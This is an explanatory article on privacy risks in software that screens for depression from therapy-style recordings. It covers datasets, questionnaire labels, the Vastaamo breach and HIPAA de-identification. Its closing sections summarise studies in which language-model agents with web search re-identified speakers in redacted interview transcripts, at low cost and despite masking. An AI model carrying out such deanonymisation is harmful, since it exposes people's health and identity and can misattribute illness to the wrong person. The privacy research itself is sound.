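# Privacy and consent risks in automated depression screening from therapy-style recordings

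## How software screens for depression from a recorded conversation

Automated depression screening uses software to estimate, from a recording of a person talking, how likely that person is to be depressed. The software analyses the sound of the voice, the words, the timing of the exchange and sometimes the face. Much of the research uses therapy-style recordings, meaning audio, video or transcripts of conversations in which a therapist, researcher, care manager or virtual interviewer asks someone about their feelings and life. Screening helps clinicians decide whom to examine further, but it does not establish whether anyone has depression.

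The most used test set is DAIC-WOZ, a shared collection of 189 research interviews. *The Distress Analysis Interview Corpus of human and computer interviews* (Gratch, Artstein and colleagues, 2014) describes the larger corpus it comes from. Participants in DAIC-WOZ had answered advertisements on Craigslist, a classified-advertising website, and had not come for treatment; the larger corpus also includes US veterans. Each participant talked with Ellie, an animated interviewer on a screen. Ellie appeared to be automatic, but two hidden operators controlled it from another room, hence "WOZ", for Wizard of Oz. Sessions lasted 7 to 33 minutes and averaged 16, according to *DAIC-WOZ Database & Extended DAIC Database*, the download page of USC ICT, the University of Southern California institute that holds the recordings.

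People want such tools because much depression goes unnoticed. Barr, Head and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the hidden burden*, estimated that 64% of people in England with clinical signs of depression in 2019 had no diagnosis, down from 68% in 2011. They inferred those signs from a low score on a short health survey, so the figure probably includes some people a psychiatrist would not call depressed. Studies based on diagnostic tests still find a large gap. *Recognition of depression by nurses in primary healthcare in Zimbabwe* cites one meta-analysis, mainly of high-income countries, in which primary care recognised 47.3% of people with depression, and another in which the figure for low- and middle-income countries was 3.9%. Questionnaires could find many of the rest, but Chen, Bedmutha and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Detection at the Point of Care*, point out that patients tire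 of them and some hold back because of stigma. Software that analyses a conversation already under way takes no extra time from patient or doctor.

But finding more cases does not necessarily help more people. *Case-finding for depression in primary care (CAIRO)* describes a World Health Organization study in 15 cities, in which patients with unrecognised depression started with milder symptoms and did no worse than those whose depression was recognised. The US Preventive Services Task Force recommends screening all adults. British guidance instead advises doctors to stay alert to depression, especially in patients who have had it before or have a disabling chronic illness, and does not recommend screening the whole population.

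### Screening, severity, monitoring and diagnosis

One recording can serve several purposes, and the papers do not always distinguish them. Screening separates people who need a closer look from those who do not. Severity estimation scores how bad the symptoms are. Monitoring compares a patient's condition now with their condition at an earlier date. Zabalza-Zudaire, Sayar-Beristain and colleagues (2026), in *The VOICE-DEP study protocol*, plan to record medical interviews partly for monitoring. Diagnosis is a clinician's judgement about whether the person meets the criteria for a disorder and whether something else explains the symptoms better.

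A tool can be good for one of these purposes and bad for another. Suppose a model always rates a certain patient five points too high. A clinician can still use it to tell whether the patient is improving, because the error is the same every month. When used for screening, the same model might wrongly flag that patient every time.

Nearly all the work relies on the Patient Health Questionnaire. The PHQ-9 asks how often, over the past two weeks, a person has had each of nine problems, such as low mood, loss of interest, poor sleep or tiredness. According to *Clinical association between current depressive symptoms and odds ratio product*, the items match the nine criteria for a major depressive episode in the DSM-5, the American psychiatric manual. Each answer scores from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), so the total runs from 0 to 27. Scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20 mark the start of mild,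 moderate, moderately severe and severe symptoms.

The PHQ-8 leaves out the PHQ-9's ninth question, on thoughts of death or self-harm, and has a maximum score of 24. Researchers tend to drop that question when nobody qualified is available to respond to a worrying answer. In *Excess Burden of Depression among HIV-Infected Persons Receiving Medical Care*, for instance, not all the interviewers were trained mental health providers. *The WONE Index as a Multidimensional Assessment of Stress Resilience* describes the sensitivity and specificity of the two versions as nearly identical, so dropping the question has little effect on accuracy.

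The usual cutoff on both versions is 10 or more. *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* reports a meta-analysis in which a PHQ-9 cutoff of 10 worked best against semi-structured diagnostic interviews. It correctly identified 85% of people with major depression and 85% of people without it. The cutoff is still a convention. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* reports that across 100 studies with 44,503 participants, the best cutoff in a single study ranged from 3 to 18, with a median of 10.

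The parent of a newborn can reach the cutoff score of 10 without meeting the criteria for a major depressive episode. Broken sleep and exhaustion nearly every day give six points, and poor appetite and poor concentration on more than half the days give another four. A clinician would find out in a few minutes that the parent isn't reporting low mood or loss of interest, and the DSM-5 requires at least one of those two for the diagnosis.

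### Why the models learn a questionnaire score

A developer trains a screening model on recordings paired with labels, adjusting the model until its output tracks the labels. In DAIC-WOZ, the label comes from the participant's answers to the PHQ-8, split at a cutoff of 10. Kang, Chou and colleagues (2026) state in *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* that these labels are screening scores, not diagnoses, and that about 30% of the participants they analysed are labelled depressed.

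Studies probably rely on questionnaires because a volunteer can fill one in alone, whereas a diagnostic interview takes up a trained person's time. *Voice Biomarkers for Depression and Anxiety* (Abramenko, Stein and Vaz, 2026) had PHQ-9 scores for 23,743 people in its training data alone. *Voice-Based Screening of Depression and Anxiety Using Machine Learning and Deep Learning* (Muntean-Codrea, Nemeș and colleagues, 2026) reviewed only work with clinician-administered assessments, which ruled out DAIC-WOZ, and found a median sample of 118 people. The Androids Corpus, used in *Depression Markers in Speech* (2026), is one of the exceptions to the reliance on questionnaires. Clinicians had diagnosed its 64 depressed speakers, and its 54 control speakers had no history of mental illness.

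The choice of label limits what a model can achieve. A model that reproduced the PHQ-9 perfectly would also reproduce its mistakes, missing about 15% of people with major depression. A voice tool might detect depression in people who play down their symptoms on a questionnaire, but the training data label these people as not depressed, so training penalizes the model for flagging them.

### From recording to score

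*Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System* (2025) followed 2,007 phone calls between health plan members and care managers through the whole screening process. The calls came from Highmark Health, an American insurer and care provider, and Ellipsis Health, a company that develops voice-based screening, analyzed them.

The software first works out who is speaking when, a step called diarisation. Speech recognition then turns the audio into text, and other software removes names and health details. The Highmark calls needed one more step, because the care managers had read the PHQ-9 aloud during them. Annotators found the questionnaire in the care manager's side of each transcript, covered that stretch of audio with white noise and deleted the text. Otherwise the model could have scored well just by using the answers to the questionnaire.

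Transcription errors carry through to the depression score. Chen and colleagues measured a word error rate of 45% on primary-care recordings from 2002 to 2006, though they think the poor audio and the placeholders in their reference transcripts inflated it. *Testing the Utility of Using Large Language Models to Create Personalized Networks* (2025) reports 97% to 99% accuracy on recent therapy sessions. If the software confuses the speakers, a doctor's remarks can count towards the patient's score.

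The software then extracts features, the measurable properties on which a model bases its score. Depression can slow movement, including the movements that produce speech. *Speech-based Depression Assessment* (Leal, Ntalampiras and Sassi) lists the acoustic signs that researchers look for: lower pitch, slower speech, more pauses, and tiny irregularities in the vibration of the vocal folds. Many newer systems, including the one from Ellipsis, instead pass the raw sound to a neural network already trained on large amounts of other speech. This makes it harder to explain why a given person scored high.

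Software can also look for signs of depression in the words alone. In the visits that Chen and colleagues studied, depressed patients used "I" and "me" more and spoke less positively. Doctors also spoke differently with depressed patients, and GPT-OSS did about as well when given only the doctor's words as when given only the patient's. GPT-OSS is a general-purpose language model with no special training for the task. The researchers told it to act as an experienced psychiatrist and return a number between 0 and 1, and it scored highest of the four models they compared. Anyone with a transcript and a capable language model can therefore attempt a screen.

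Software can also use the timing of a conversation. Kang and colleagues computed 24 timing measurements from DAIC-WOZ, such as how long a participant took to answer Ellie. They combined three models and got the best result by giving timing a weight of 0.7, words 0.3 and the sound of the voice zero. They call the finding preliminary because they tuned the weights on only 33 interviews. DAIC-WOZ also includes measurements of participants' faces, so researchers can add expression or gaze.

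The model then produces a score. Ellipsis takes a weighted sum of two outputs, one from the sound and one from the words, and reports it as a predicted PHQ-8 total. The model that Abramenko and colleagues built at the voice-analysis company Kintsugi needs at least 30 seconds of speech and returns a number that tends to rise with the PHQ-9 score. The software then uses a threshold to classify the result as positive, negative or, in some designs, indeterminate.

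Screening tools deliver their results in different ways. Kintsugi's *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, a slide deck on the US Food and Drug Administration's website, describes a tool that runs in the background of a telehealth visit or care-management call and cues the clinician to explore further. The slides call it "invisible to the patient". One Mind's *Ellipsis Health* (2024) describes a product that directs callers to different care pathways according to severity. *Entropy-Dominated Temporal Vocal Dynamics as Digital Biomarkers for Depression Detection* (2026) describes a more cautious design, in which the software withholds a score if the audio is poor and a clinician reviews any scores it gives.

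### What the accuracy figures mean

Sensitivity is the share of depressed people whom a screen flags, and specificity is the share of people without depression whom it clears. Lowering the screen's threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity, because it flags more people both with and without depression. Both figures are imprecise when the test set is small. The test portion of DAIC-WOZ that Kang and colleagues used holds 14 depressed participants, so each additional miss lowers sensitivity by about seven percentage points.

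A flagged patient's chance of having the condition is the screen's positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have it. This depends on how common the condition is. In a group of 1,000 people of whom 30% are depressed, as in DAIC-WOZ, a screen with 85% sensitivity and 85% specificity, the figures for the PHQ-9 itself, would flag 255 depressed people and 105 others, for a positive predictive value of 71%. If only 10% were depressed, the share with major depression in the 100 PHQ-9 studies, it would flag 85 depressed people and 135 others, and the value would fall to 39%. The CAIRO paper gives this excess of false alarms over correct ones as one reason why British guidance does not favour population screening.

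Researchers often report the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen person with depression higher than a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUCs for the Highmark calls and the primary-care visits were roughly 0.77 to 0.83. Because the AUC covers every possible threshold, a clinic cannot tell from it how many of its patients a particular threshold would flag by mistake.

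### Where the recordings come from

Most published work uses interviews recorded for research, such as DAIC-WOZ, but the software is intended for use in other settings. Companies cannot simply train on DAIC-WOZ, because its consent terms restrict it to academics and other non-profit researchers.

Health-plan and telehealth calls are the main commercial setting, but developers differ in whether they train their models on such calls. Ellipsis trained its model on its own collections of speech and then tuned it on two-thirds of the Highmark calls, so the final test used the same kind of conversation as the tuning. Kintsugi pitched its tool for similar calls, but the model that Abramenko and colleagues describe was trained on recordings of people talking alone into a phone, tablet or laptop for about a minute about a favourite holiday, sport or actor. Those recordings contain no second speaker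 and no talk of illness. The developers reasonably wanted a model that would work on any subject, but testing it on more monologues cannot show how well it works on a conversation about someone's diabetes.

Ambient scribes, programs that record a clinical visit and draft the clinician's notes, could supply far more material. Chen and colleagues present their work as a step toward screening scribe recordings. As a stand-in, they used 1,108 visits from a trial of doctors' communication skills that ended two decades ago, so their results do not show how a screen would perform in a current product. Vendors are already promoting the combination of ambient scribes and voice analysis. O'Connell (2026), who runs Canary Speech, a company in that business, forecasts in *2027 Trends in Vocal Biomarkers and Ambient Listening to Watch* that both technologies will move into hospital wards. Independent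 testing in everyday conditions is scarce. Of the 37 evaluations that Muntean-Codrea and colleagues reviewed, three took place in a working clinical or community setting.

Real psychotherapy sessions contain the most intimate material but are used least in training. The therapy transcripts mentioned above came from 77 one-hour sessions with six clients, only one of whom had a diagnosis of major depression. Researchers used them to map how each client's problems contributed to one another, not to screen for depression, and six clients would be far too few to train a screen. It is easier to use an existing screen on therapy clients. Kintsugi's slides list Dreavita, a behavioural-health platform founded by a family therapist, as a customer, and report that clinicians there described the tool as a "sixth sense" for when patients were starting to struggle. Kintsugi has since announced the end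 of its commercial operations and released its core work to the public, so a therapist, an employer or a relative with a recording can now download the model.

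## What a clinical interview recording discloses

Privacy, confidentiality and legal privilege protect the person on a recording in different ways. Privacy is a person's ability to decide who learns what about them. Confidentiality is the duty of someone entrusted with information, such as a therapist, not to pass it on. Privilege is a rule of evidence that lets a patient keep what they told a therapist out of court. The US Supreme Court recognised it for federal cases in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), in which the family of a man shot dead by a police officer wanted to use notes from the officer's counselling sessions in their lawsuit.

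A stranger who overhears a session through a thin wall intrudes on the patient's privacy but doesn't breach confidentiality, because the stranger never promised to keep the session secret. A therapist who retells the session at a dinner party does breach confidentiality. If a lawyer demands the therapist's notes for a trial, the patient may be able to block their disclosure by claiming privilege.

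Many therapy-style recordings probably fall outside privilege, which depends on a patient's relationship with a therapist. A volunteer talking to Ellie has no therapist, and neither does a health plan member talking to a care manager by phone. A person can also lose privacy without a breach of confidentiality. For example, a contractor might score a member's call for depression and send the result only to that member's care manager, as the contract allows. The care manager would then know something that the member never chose to tell.

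### Spoken, involuntary and inferred disclosure

A recording discloses information in three layers. The spoken layer is what people deliberately say, and it holds far more than a questionnaire, which yields nine numbers. *Automated quality assessment of cognitive behavioral therapy sessions* (Flemotomos, Martinez and colleagues, 2021) describes software trained on real therapy sessions that averaged 36 minutes and, judging by its figures, about 5,500 words.

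A clinical interview recording can disclose things the speaker didn't intend to share, through their voice, face, manner of speaking and choice of words. A listener may notice an accent, a rough age or a voice close to tears, and may recognise the speaker. According to *Machine Learning and Natural Language Processing in Mental Health* (Le Glaz, Haralambous and colleagues, 2021), language analysis can give insight into someone's education, socioeconomic status, living conditions and cultural background.

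The inferred layer is what a model derives from the other layers, such as a depression score. The speaker never stated it and may not know it. Patients can choose not to mention a divorce, but they have little control over how long they pause before each answer. The inferred layer also grows after the recording ends, because researchers can run newer models on a 2014 interview and learn things that nobody could have learned from it at the time.

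If an actor reads a patient's transcript aloud on camera, the recording still discloses what the patient said. A friend who knows about her failed marriage and her brother in prison might recognise the story. Most of what a speaker reveals involuntarily, such as face and accent, now comes from the actor, but the choice of words is still the patient's.

When an actor's voice replaces a patient's, whose depression the software scores depends on the model. A model that uses only the words would rate the patient, while one that uses only the sound would rate the actor, or at least his performance. The Ellipsis score uses both, so it would not accurately describe either person. Replacing a patient's voice therefore does little to protect her privacy if her story is unchanged.

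Unlike a patient in a clinical interview, a patient reading a bedtime story aloud says nothing about herself, but a voice model can still score her for depression. Kintsugi trained its model on monologues that were fairly close to this kind of speech.

### Whether a wrong score is health information

A depression score may count as health data even when it is wrong. China's national guide to health data security uses a definition that covers health-related data "obtained after processing personal health data", as quoted by Yan and Liu (2026) in *Context-Aware Classification and Grading of Sensitive Information in Online Conversational Health Data*, and does not require the result to be correct. If the software gives a healthy man a score of 17, he could therefore have a complaint about privacy as well as accuracy, although one could argue that a false score reveals nothing about his health.

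Wrong scores also need protection because, in practice, nobody knows which ones are wrong until a clinician has examined the person. In the earlier example, where 10% of the group were depressed, 135 of the 220 people flagged did not have depression. A rule that protected only correct scores would leave those 135 people exposed. It would also reveal that the other 85 had depression, since anyone could guess why their scores stayed secret.

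In their scheme for grading sensitive information about sexually transmitted infections, Yan and Liu put a confirmed infection at level 5, the most sensitive, and a suspected or ruled-out infection at level 2. They make this distinction because people often ask a doctor online about a disease they do not have.

Level 2 suits a passing question better than a depression score, because the Chinese guide describes level 2 as data that cannot be identified, and a clinic keeps a screening score next to the patient's name. An employer who saw the score might act on it without waiting for a diagnosis. A negative result can also be sensitive, since it shows that the person took the test, and Yan and Liu put it at level 3, above a mere suspicion. It makes sense to treat any score about an identifiable person as health information, whether or not the score is right, although legal definitions vary.

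### Why these interviews draw out so much

The order of the questions encourages people to talk. In *It's Only a Computer*, Gratch, Lucas and colleagues describe a virtual interviewer that starts with easy questions, such as where the person is from. It then asks about symptoms, such as how easily they get a good night's sleep, and ends with more cheerful questions, such as what they are most proud of. It also nods, offers sympathy and asks the person to say more. The designers based its questions and responses on an analysis of face-to-face interviews.

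Open questions bring out much more than depression screening requires. In *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues, 2017), the interviewer asked military service members whether they avoided reminders of past events. One described trying to leave such situations early and not talk to "those people". The researchers needed only a yes or no and coded the answer as yes, but the recording still contains the full answer. Small talk can also be sensitive. The Chinese guide puts hobbies and beliefs at level 4, along with names and identity card numbers.

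Patients also cannot say much about their lives without mentioning other people. A patient who explains why she sleeps badly may describe her husband's drinking, her mother's dementia or a manager who shouts at her, and none of them agreed to the recording. Yan and Liu's test examples for language models include two that differ only in whether "I" or "my mother" tested positive. Software that misses the difference would attribute the mother's illness to the patient, but even software that catches it has found health information about someone who was not in the conversation.

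Patients aren't expected to get their mothers' permission before discussing them with a therapist, and requiring it would make therapy impossible. Asking a mother afterwards would also reveal what the patient had said. In ordinary therapy, confidentiality largely addresses this problem because the therapist is meant to keep the story private. That protection weakens once a company or university copies the recording for another purpose. Removing names helps, but a relative may still be recognisable from the details.

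A recording can also capture people other than the patient. Flemotomos and colleagues used 1,118 sessions from community clinics, including some group therapy, where one recording contains several patients' disclosures. Some of the services were for children, homeless people or people with substance use problems. The researchers wanted to rate the therapists, not the patients. Trained raters had scored 76% of the sessions below the mark for competent practice, so the recordings also contain information that could embarrass a therapist or lead to lost work.

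### Lowering the guard in front of a computer

In 2014 Gratch and colleagues tested whether people are less guarded when they think nobody is watching. They recruited 239 people through Craigslist to talk to the virtual interviewer. They told some participants, chosen at random, that artificial intelligence controlled it, and told the others that a colleague in another room controlled it and could see and hear them. The researchers separately varied whether a person or AI actually controlled the interviewer, so some participants who believed they were talking to a machine had a human operator.

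The researchers excluded participants who afterwards gave the wrong answer about who controlled the interviewer, sessions in which the operator had learned what the participant believed, and sessions in which the system failed. This left 77 people in each group. Those who believed they faced a computer scored 16.54 on a scale of fear of being judged, against 18.61 for the others. On a scale of impression management, the effort to appear in a good light, the scores were 56.29 and 59.76. Who was really in control made no significant difference to either score.

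The effects are modest. The paper gives the difference in fear as 0.75 standard deviations, but its own means and standard errors imply roughly 0.4. The result for impression management is right at the usual threshold for statistical significance. More than a third of the recruits were lost after random assignment, which makes it less certain that the two groups were alike.

Participants' remarks fit the finding, though. One participant who knew about the people in the other room told the researchers, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

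That experiment measured how people felt, not how much they disclosed. A companion paper that Gale Lucas led the same year also looked at their behaviour. As Le Glaz and colleagues summarise it, people who believed they were talking to a computer found it easier to express the severity of their emotions, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose. Le Glaz and colleagues warn that the choice of participants or the system's design may have biased these findings.

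After a deployment, US service members fill in a health form that goes into their military record, and some fear losing a posting or a security clearance if they admit to symptoms. In the later study, Lucas and colleagues used three questions about post-traumatic stress disorder to compare the symptoms service members reported on this form, on an anonymous version and to the virtual interviewer. The 24 National Guard members in the analysis reported an average of 0.25 symptoms on the official form, 0.33 on the anonymous one and 0.79 to the interviewer.

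The interviewer had worded its questions more openly than the forms did, so the researchers ran a second study with identical wording. The 126 service members and veterans in it reported an average of 1.21 symptoms to the interviewer and 1.05 on the anonymous form, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap was clear only among people with milder symptoms, who reported an average of 0.53 to the interviewer and 0.17 on the form. Everyone had filled in the anonymous form first, which may have helped them remember more in the interview. No clinician checked whether the extra symptoms were real.

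Fuller answers can help a patient get treatment, and USC Today, the university's news site, said the 2014 research gave doctors "compelling reasons" to start using virtual humans for screening. But a design that encourages people to open up also makes them less careful, and what they say stays in the recording. Gratch and colleagues quote an older explanation that people confide in computers partly because of "an illusion of privacy". The researchers promised both groups anonymity, meaning that nobody else would be in the room, but the system still took in each participant's voice and image.

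People seem to care more about who is judging them now than about who will look later. Gratch and colleagues describe a survey method in which respondents write down an answer and seal it in an envelope so the interviewer does not see it. This makes people more honest, even though they know someone will eventually read the answer. Nearly everyone who examines a shared recording does so after the interview.

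An interviewer does not have to mislead people to get good answers. The National Guard members heard that nobody would observe the interview and that the videos would stay within the research team, and they still reported more to the interviewer than on either form. Neither study tested a warning that strangers might download the recording or that software might score it for depression. The advantage may also fade. Gratch and colleagues cite a study in which patients who repeatedly talked to a virtual human became more concerned with making a good impression.

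### What happened when therapy records got out

The best-known case is the breach of Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy provider. According to Kaleva's *Aleksanteri Kivimäki on etsintäkuulutettu* (2026), a Finnish newspaper report, the courts found that Aleksanteri Kivimäki broke into Vastaamo's systems in November 2018 and downloaded the patient database. He then published information about some 33,000 people online. Patients received ransom demands that threatened to expose their therapy. Security Affairs' *Notorious Finnish Hacker sentenced to more than six years in prison* reports that the demands were for 200 or 500 euros each and that about 20 people paid.

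The small number of payments is a poor measure of the harm. About 24,000 people filed criminal complaints, according to SecurityWeek, and in 2024 a district court convicted Kivimäki of nearly 21,000 attempts at aggravated blackmail, among other crimes. The judges called the blackmail "ruthlessly taking advantage of another person's special weakness", according to the BBC's *Hacker jailed for blackmailing therapy patients*. Kivimäki had maintained his innocence.

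An appeal court raised Kivimäki's sentence to six years and 11 months in February 2026. The sentence became final on July 13, when the Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal. He was no longer in custody by then, because the appeal court had released him the previous autumn while the case continued. The Record's *Finland issues wanted notice for hacker behind massive psychotherapy data breach* reports that police issued a wanted notice for him at the request of the agency that runs Finland's prisons. His lawyer believed he was abroad.

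In Finland, victims of the Vastaamo data breach can receive between 1,000 and 2,000 euros for their suffering, depending on how sensitive their therapy information was (Piiroinen, 2026, *Vastaamo-uhrien korvausten maksimi 2 000 euroon*). The country's Insurance Court set those amounts in a group of rulings and raised the awards of 11 victims, according to Kaleva's *Vakuutusoikeus korotti yli kymmenen Vastaamo-uhrin kärsimyskorvauksia* (2026).

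The Vastaamo files were written records, so they held only what therapists chose to write down. Stolen recordings would also have exposed patients' voices and exact words, and anyone with a screening model could have used them to produce depression scores.

*Wired* reported in September 2024 that the security researcher Jeremiah Fowler had found a database open to the internet without a password at Confidant Health, an American company that treats addiction and mental illness online. The database included audio and video of therapy sessions, intake notes and medical histories. The company closed off access after Fowler reported the problem. His discovery does not show that anyone else copied the files.

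## Removing identity from transcripts

A leaked transcript does less harm if nobody can tell who is speaking, so organisations usually remove identifying details before sharing or reusing transcripts. They describe the result in three ways, which imply different levels of protection.

De-identification means removing or changing details that point to a person until the record meets a stated standard, though some risk of identification may remain. Pseudonymisation means replacing a person's name with a code, such as "client 12", while someone keeps the key that links the two. Anonymisation is stricter than either because it requires that nobody can reasonably work out whose record it is. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation does not apply to anonymous data, but it protects pseudonymised data held by anyone who could reasonably reverse the coding.

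If a clinic replaces Anna's name with "client 12" in her transcripts and keeps the list of codes in a safe, it has pseudonymised the transcripts. Destroying the list would not make them anonymous if Anna mentions that she is the only woman on her town's fire crew, because that detail could still identify her.

Researchers sometimes describe records as fully anonymized when patients may still be identifiable. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), which tests language models on records from a Romanian psychiatric hospital, calls those records "fully anonymized", and an ethics committee waived patients' consent partly for that reason. The hospital had removed names, addresses and identity numbers. The researchers then removed exact dates, places and other distinctive content to lower the risk further, which suggests that the records still carried some risk when the hospital handed them over.

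*Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026) describes 1,610 therapy sessions from 37 clients as anonymised under the rules of HIPAA, the main US law on health privacy. HIPAA sets a standard for de-identification, which allows some remaining risk of re-identification. The clients averaged about 44 sessions each, so the transcripts could contain much of a person's life story even without a name.

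### The two HIPAA routes

HIPAA offers two ways to de-identify a record, Safe Harbor and Expert Determination. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explains both in its guidance.

Safe Harbor is a checklist of 18 kinds of identifier. An organisation must remove them whether they belong to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers or household members:

- names, places smaller than a state, and dates more specific than a year (ages over 89 become "90 or older");
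- phone numbers, fax numbers, email addresses, web addresses and internet (IP) addresses;
- social security, medical record, health plan, account and licence numbers;
- vehicle and device identifiers;
- full-face photographs, and biometric identifiers such as fingerprints and voiceprints;
- any other unique number, characteristic or code.

The organisation must also have no "actual knowledge" that what remains could identify the patient. Job titles are not on the list, but in an example from HHS, the organisation would have to remove a description of the patient as a former president of the state university. It would also fail the test if it knew that a researcher receiving the data would recognise a relative from a particular series of operations. But knowing of studies in which experts re-identified records, linking them back to particular people, does not by itself count as actual knowledge.

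Expert Determination relies on judgement instead of a checklist. Someone with statistical expertise has to conclude that the expected recipient has only a "very small" chance of identifying anyone, even using other available information, and document the reasons. HHS sets no number for "very small" and doesn't require the expert to hold a particular degree.

The expert considers how unusual the details are and whether another source links them to names. HHS cites estimates that date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code together single out more than half of US residents, compared with about 0.04% for year of birth, sex and the first three digits of the ZIP code. Some experts put an expiry date on their approval because technology and the available public data change.

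A small clinic can follow Safe Harbor without hiring a statistician, but Expert Determination probably suits therapy transcripts better because an expert can consider the transcript as a whole. Once a record meets either standard, HIPAA's privacy rule no longer restricts what the organisation does with it.

### What DAIC-WOZ removed

According to the 2014 paper on DAIC-WOZ, two annotators followed a rule written for the corpus, tagging names, dates, schools and employers for removal. They kept places as large as Santa Monica and institutions as large as the Marines, presumably because so many people share them.

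Safe Harbor is stricter about places and would require removing Santa Monica, a city of about 90,000 people. But an organisation could keep the first three digits of the city's ZIP codes, 904, because the area they cover has more than 20,000 people. It would probably have to remove mentions of the Marines whenever a participant had served in them, since Safe Harbor's checklist covers employers' names. DAIC's rule is more explicit about schools, which the checklist does not mention.

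HIPAA almost certainly did not apply to DAIC-WOZ, so the corpus did not have to meet either standard. The law covers health plans, healthcare providers that handle certain transactions electronically, clearinghouses that process those transactions, and contractors that handle patient information for any of them. The institute that recorded DAIC-WOZ was interviewing volunteers from Craigslist, not treating or insuring them. The Highmark calls are different because Highmark is a health plan. HIPAA can therefore protect an answer about poor sleep given to a Highmark care manager without protecting the same answer given to Ellie.

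### What redaction leaves in a life story

Consider an invented excerpt from a therapy session:

> I'm Karen Doyle. I've taught chemistry at Alder Creek High in Fresno, California, since 2009, and I coach water polo. On March 3, a week after I lost the twins, the police arrested my husband Mark at the school fundraiser. I've hardly slept since. Dr. Patel says it's grief, but mostly I'm ashamed.

After someone works through the Safe Harbor checklist, it might look like this:

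> I'm NAME. I've taught chemistry at EMPLOYER in CITY, California, since 2009, and I coach water polo. On DATE, a week after I lost the twins, the police arrested my husband NAME at the school fundraiser. I've hardly slept since. Dr. Patel says it's grief, but mostly I'm ashamed.

Dr. Patel's name can stay because Safe Harbor does not require removing providers' names. DAIC's rule would also keep the mention of Fresno, which is much larger than Santa Monica.

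Most of the remaining facts are ordinary, but few people share all of them. Suppose California had 4,000 chemistry teachers, of whom 1 in 40 coached water polo and 1 in 20 had started their current job in 2009. If those two facts were unrelated, about five people would fit both (4,000 × 1/40 × 1/20 = 5). Adding the arrest would probably narrow the five to one. A stranger would still need something like a news report to identify her, but anyone who was at the fundraiser would recognize her immediately.

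The actual-knowledge condition might require the clinic to remove the arrest. HHS accepts that narratives about a patient's history or lifestyle can readily identify them, and a clinic employee who remembered the arrest would have to cut it. But if a clinic uses software to redact thousands of transcripts, its employees may never read them. Cutting the arrest would also remove a likely reason for Karen's shame and lost sleep.

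Both software and people also miss some of the listed identifiers. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a case in which a model trained on one set of clinical notes found only 39% of the names in another hospital's nursing notes, while simpler tools that look words up in dictionaries found 97%. In a 2008 study cited in *Towards Automatic Generation of Shareable Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Neural Language Models* (2019), 14 clinicians marked identifiers by hand in 130 notes, and individual clinicians found between 63% and 94% of the identifiers.

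### How often researchers re-identified people

Better detection of identifiers would still leave some patients identifiable. *DIRI* (2024) tested real notes from Weill Cornell Medicine, a New York medical school, after masking everything that current tools recognised as an identifier. A system built on language models still matched the notes to the right person for 9% of patients in a database of several thousand. The system could search the patient database, so the result is more relevant to the risk from someone inside a hospital than from a stranger.

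A stranger can now sometimes identify the speaker in a redacted transcript by using a language model to search the public web. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic released 1,250 partly redacted interviews in which an AI interviewer asked professionals about using AI at work. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined the 125 interviews with scientists and found 24 that mentioned at least one publication. Language models with web search found the publication behind six of the 24, and Li checked each match by hand.

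Those six are a quarter of the interviews Li attempted, but about 5% of all the scientists. Finding a paper with several authors only narrows the speaker down to a short list, but some of the six had described a thesis, which has one author and so identifies the speaker. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. In several cases, the AI interviewer's follow-up questions had drawn out the details that made the match possible, and Ellie also encourages people to say more.

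Li reported the findings to Anthropic, which replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and had been advised to leave out identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. The company called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Interviewees may not have seen the redaction that way, because the script for the general workforce promised that nothing they said would be "personally attributed" to them.

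Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, extended the test to all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches (3.4%) that passed their checks. Most matches required the same person to come up in at least three of four separate runs. Nobody outside the company knows who the interviewees were, so some of the 43 matches may be wrong, and Wen and Li may have missed others.

To get around this, the researchers generated 822 synthetic interviews based on real people who had posted about themselves on Reddit with links to public pages, so they knew the right answers. They tested 15 configurations (models with particular settings), and the best five named the right person in 47% to 48% of interviews. The six strongest configurations were right 89% to 97% of the time when they gave a name with high confidence. Someone trying to identify speakers could therefore discard most of the wrong guesses by ignoring low-confidence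 names.

The researchers then tested masking on 143 of the synthetic interviews, using Presidio, a free Microsoft tool that finds and hides names, places and similar details. After masking, at least one of 12 configurations still identified the speaker in 85.3% of them. At least one configuration had identified each of these speakers before masking, so the 85.3% rate does not apply to redacted interviews in general. The researchers had also removed direct identifiers earlier, and Presidio changed only 0.42% of the characters. On average, masking lowered a configuration's success rate from 75.1% to 62.0%.

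Wrong matches can also do harm. In some failed attempts, the model found the right person in its search results but gave a different answer. In 81.6% of those cases, it named another specific person. If the transcript came from therapy, that person could be linked to depression they never had.

### Who would recognise a patient

The interviews in these web-search tests were about work, not therapy, and the synthetic ones described people who had chosen to put their lives online. Success also depended heavily on a speaker's public record. In the tests by Wen and Li, configurations confidently and correctly named, on average, 51% of professors but only 6% of actors, whose film credits overlap with those of many colleagues. Someone who talks to a therapist about a marriage and a bad back may mention far less that a web search could find.

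A relative or colleague may be the more likely threat to such a patient. They already know the story, so they don't need a search engine, and they may have a reason to care who told it. An ex-husband in a custody dispute could recognise his own marriage in a transcript even with every name removed. The web-search studies did not test this, and their rates could greatly understate how often people who know the patient would recognise them. But a relative would first have to come across the transcript, which is unlikely if only a few researchers can open it.

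According to *Should free-text data in electronic medical records be shared for research?*, many UK organisations refuse to release medical text even after de-identification because they judge the risk too high. But the few research groups that work inside health trusts, where the text never leaves the clinical environment, have a good record of protecting privacy and have produced useful findings. Restricting who can read a transcript may therefore matter as much as removing identifying details from it.

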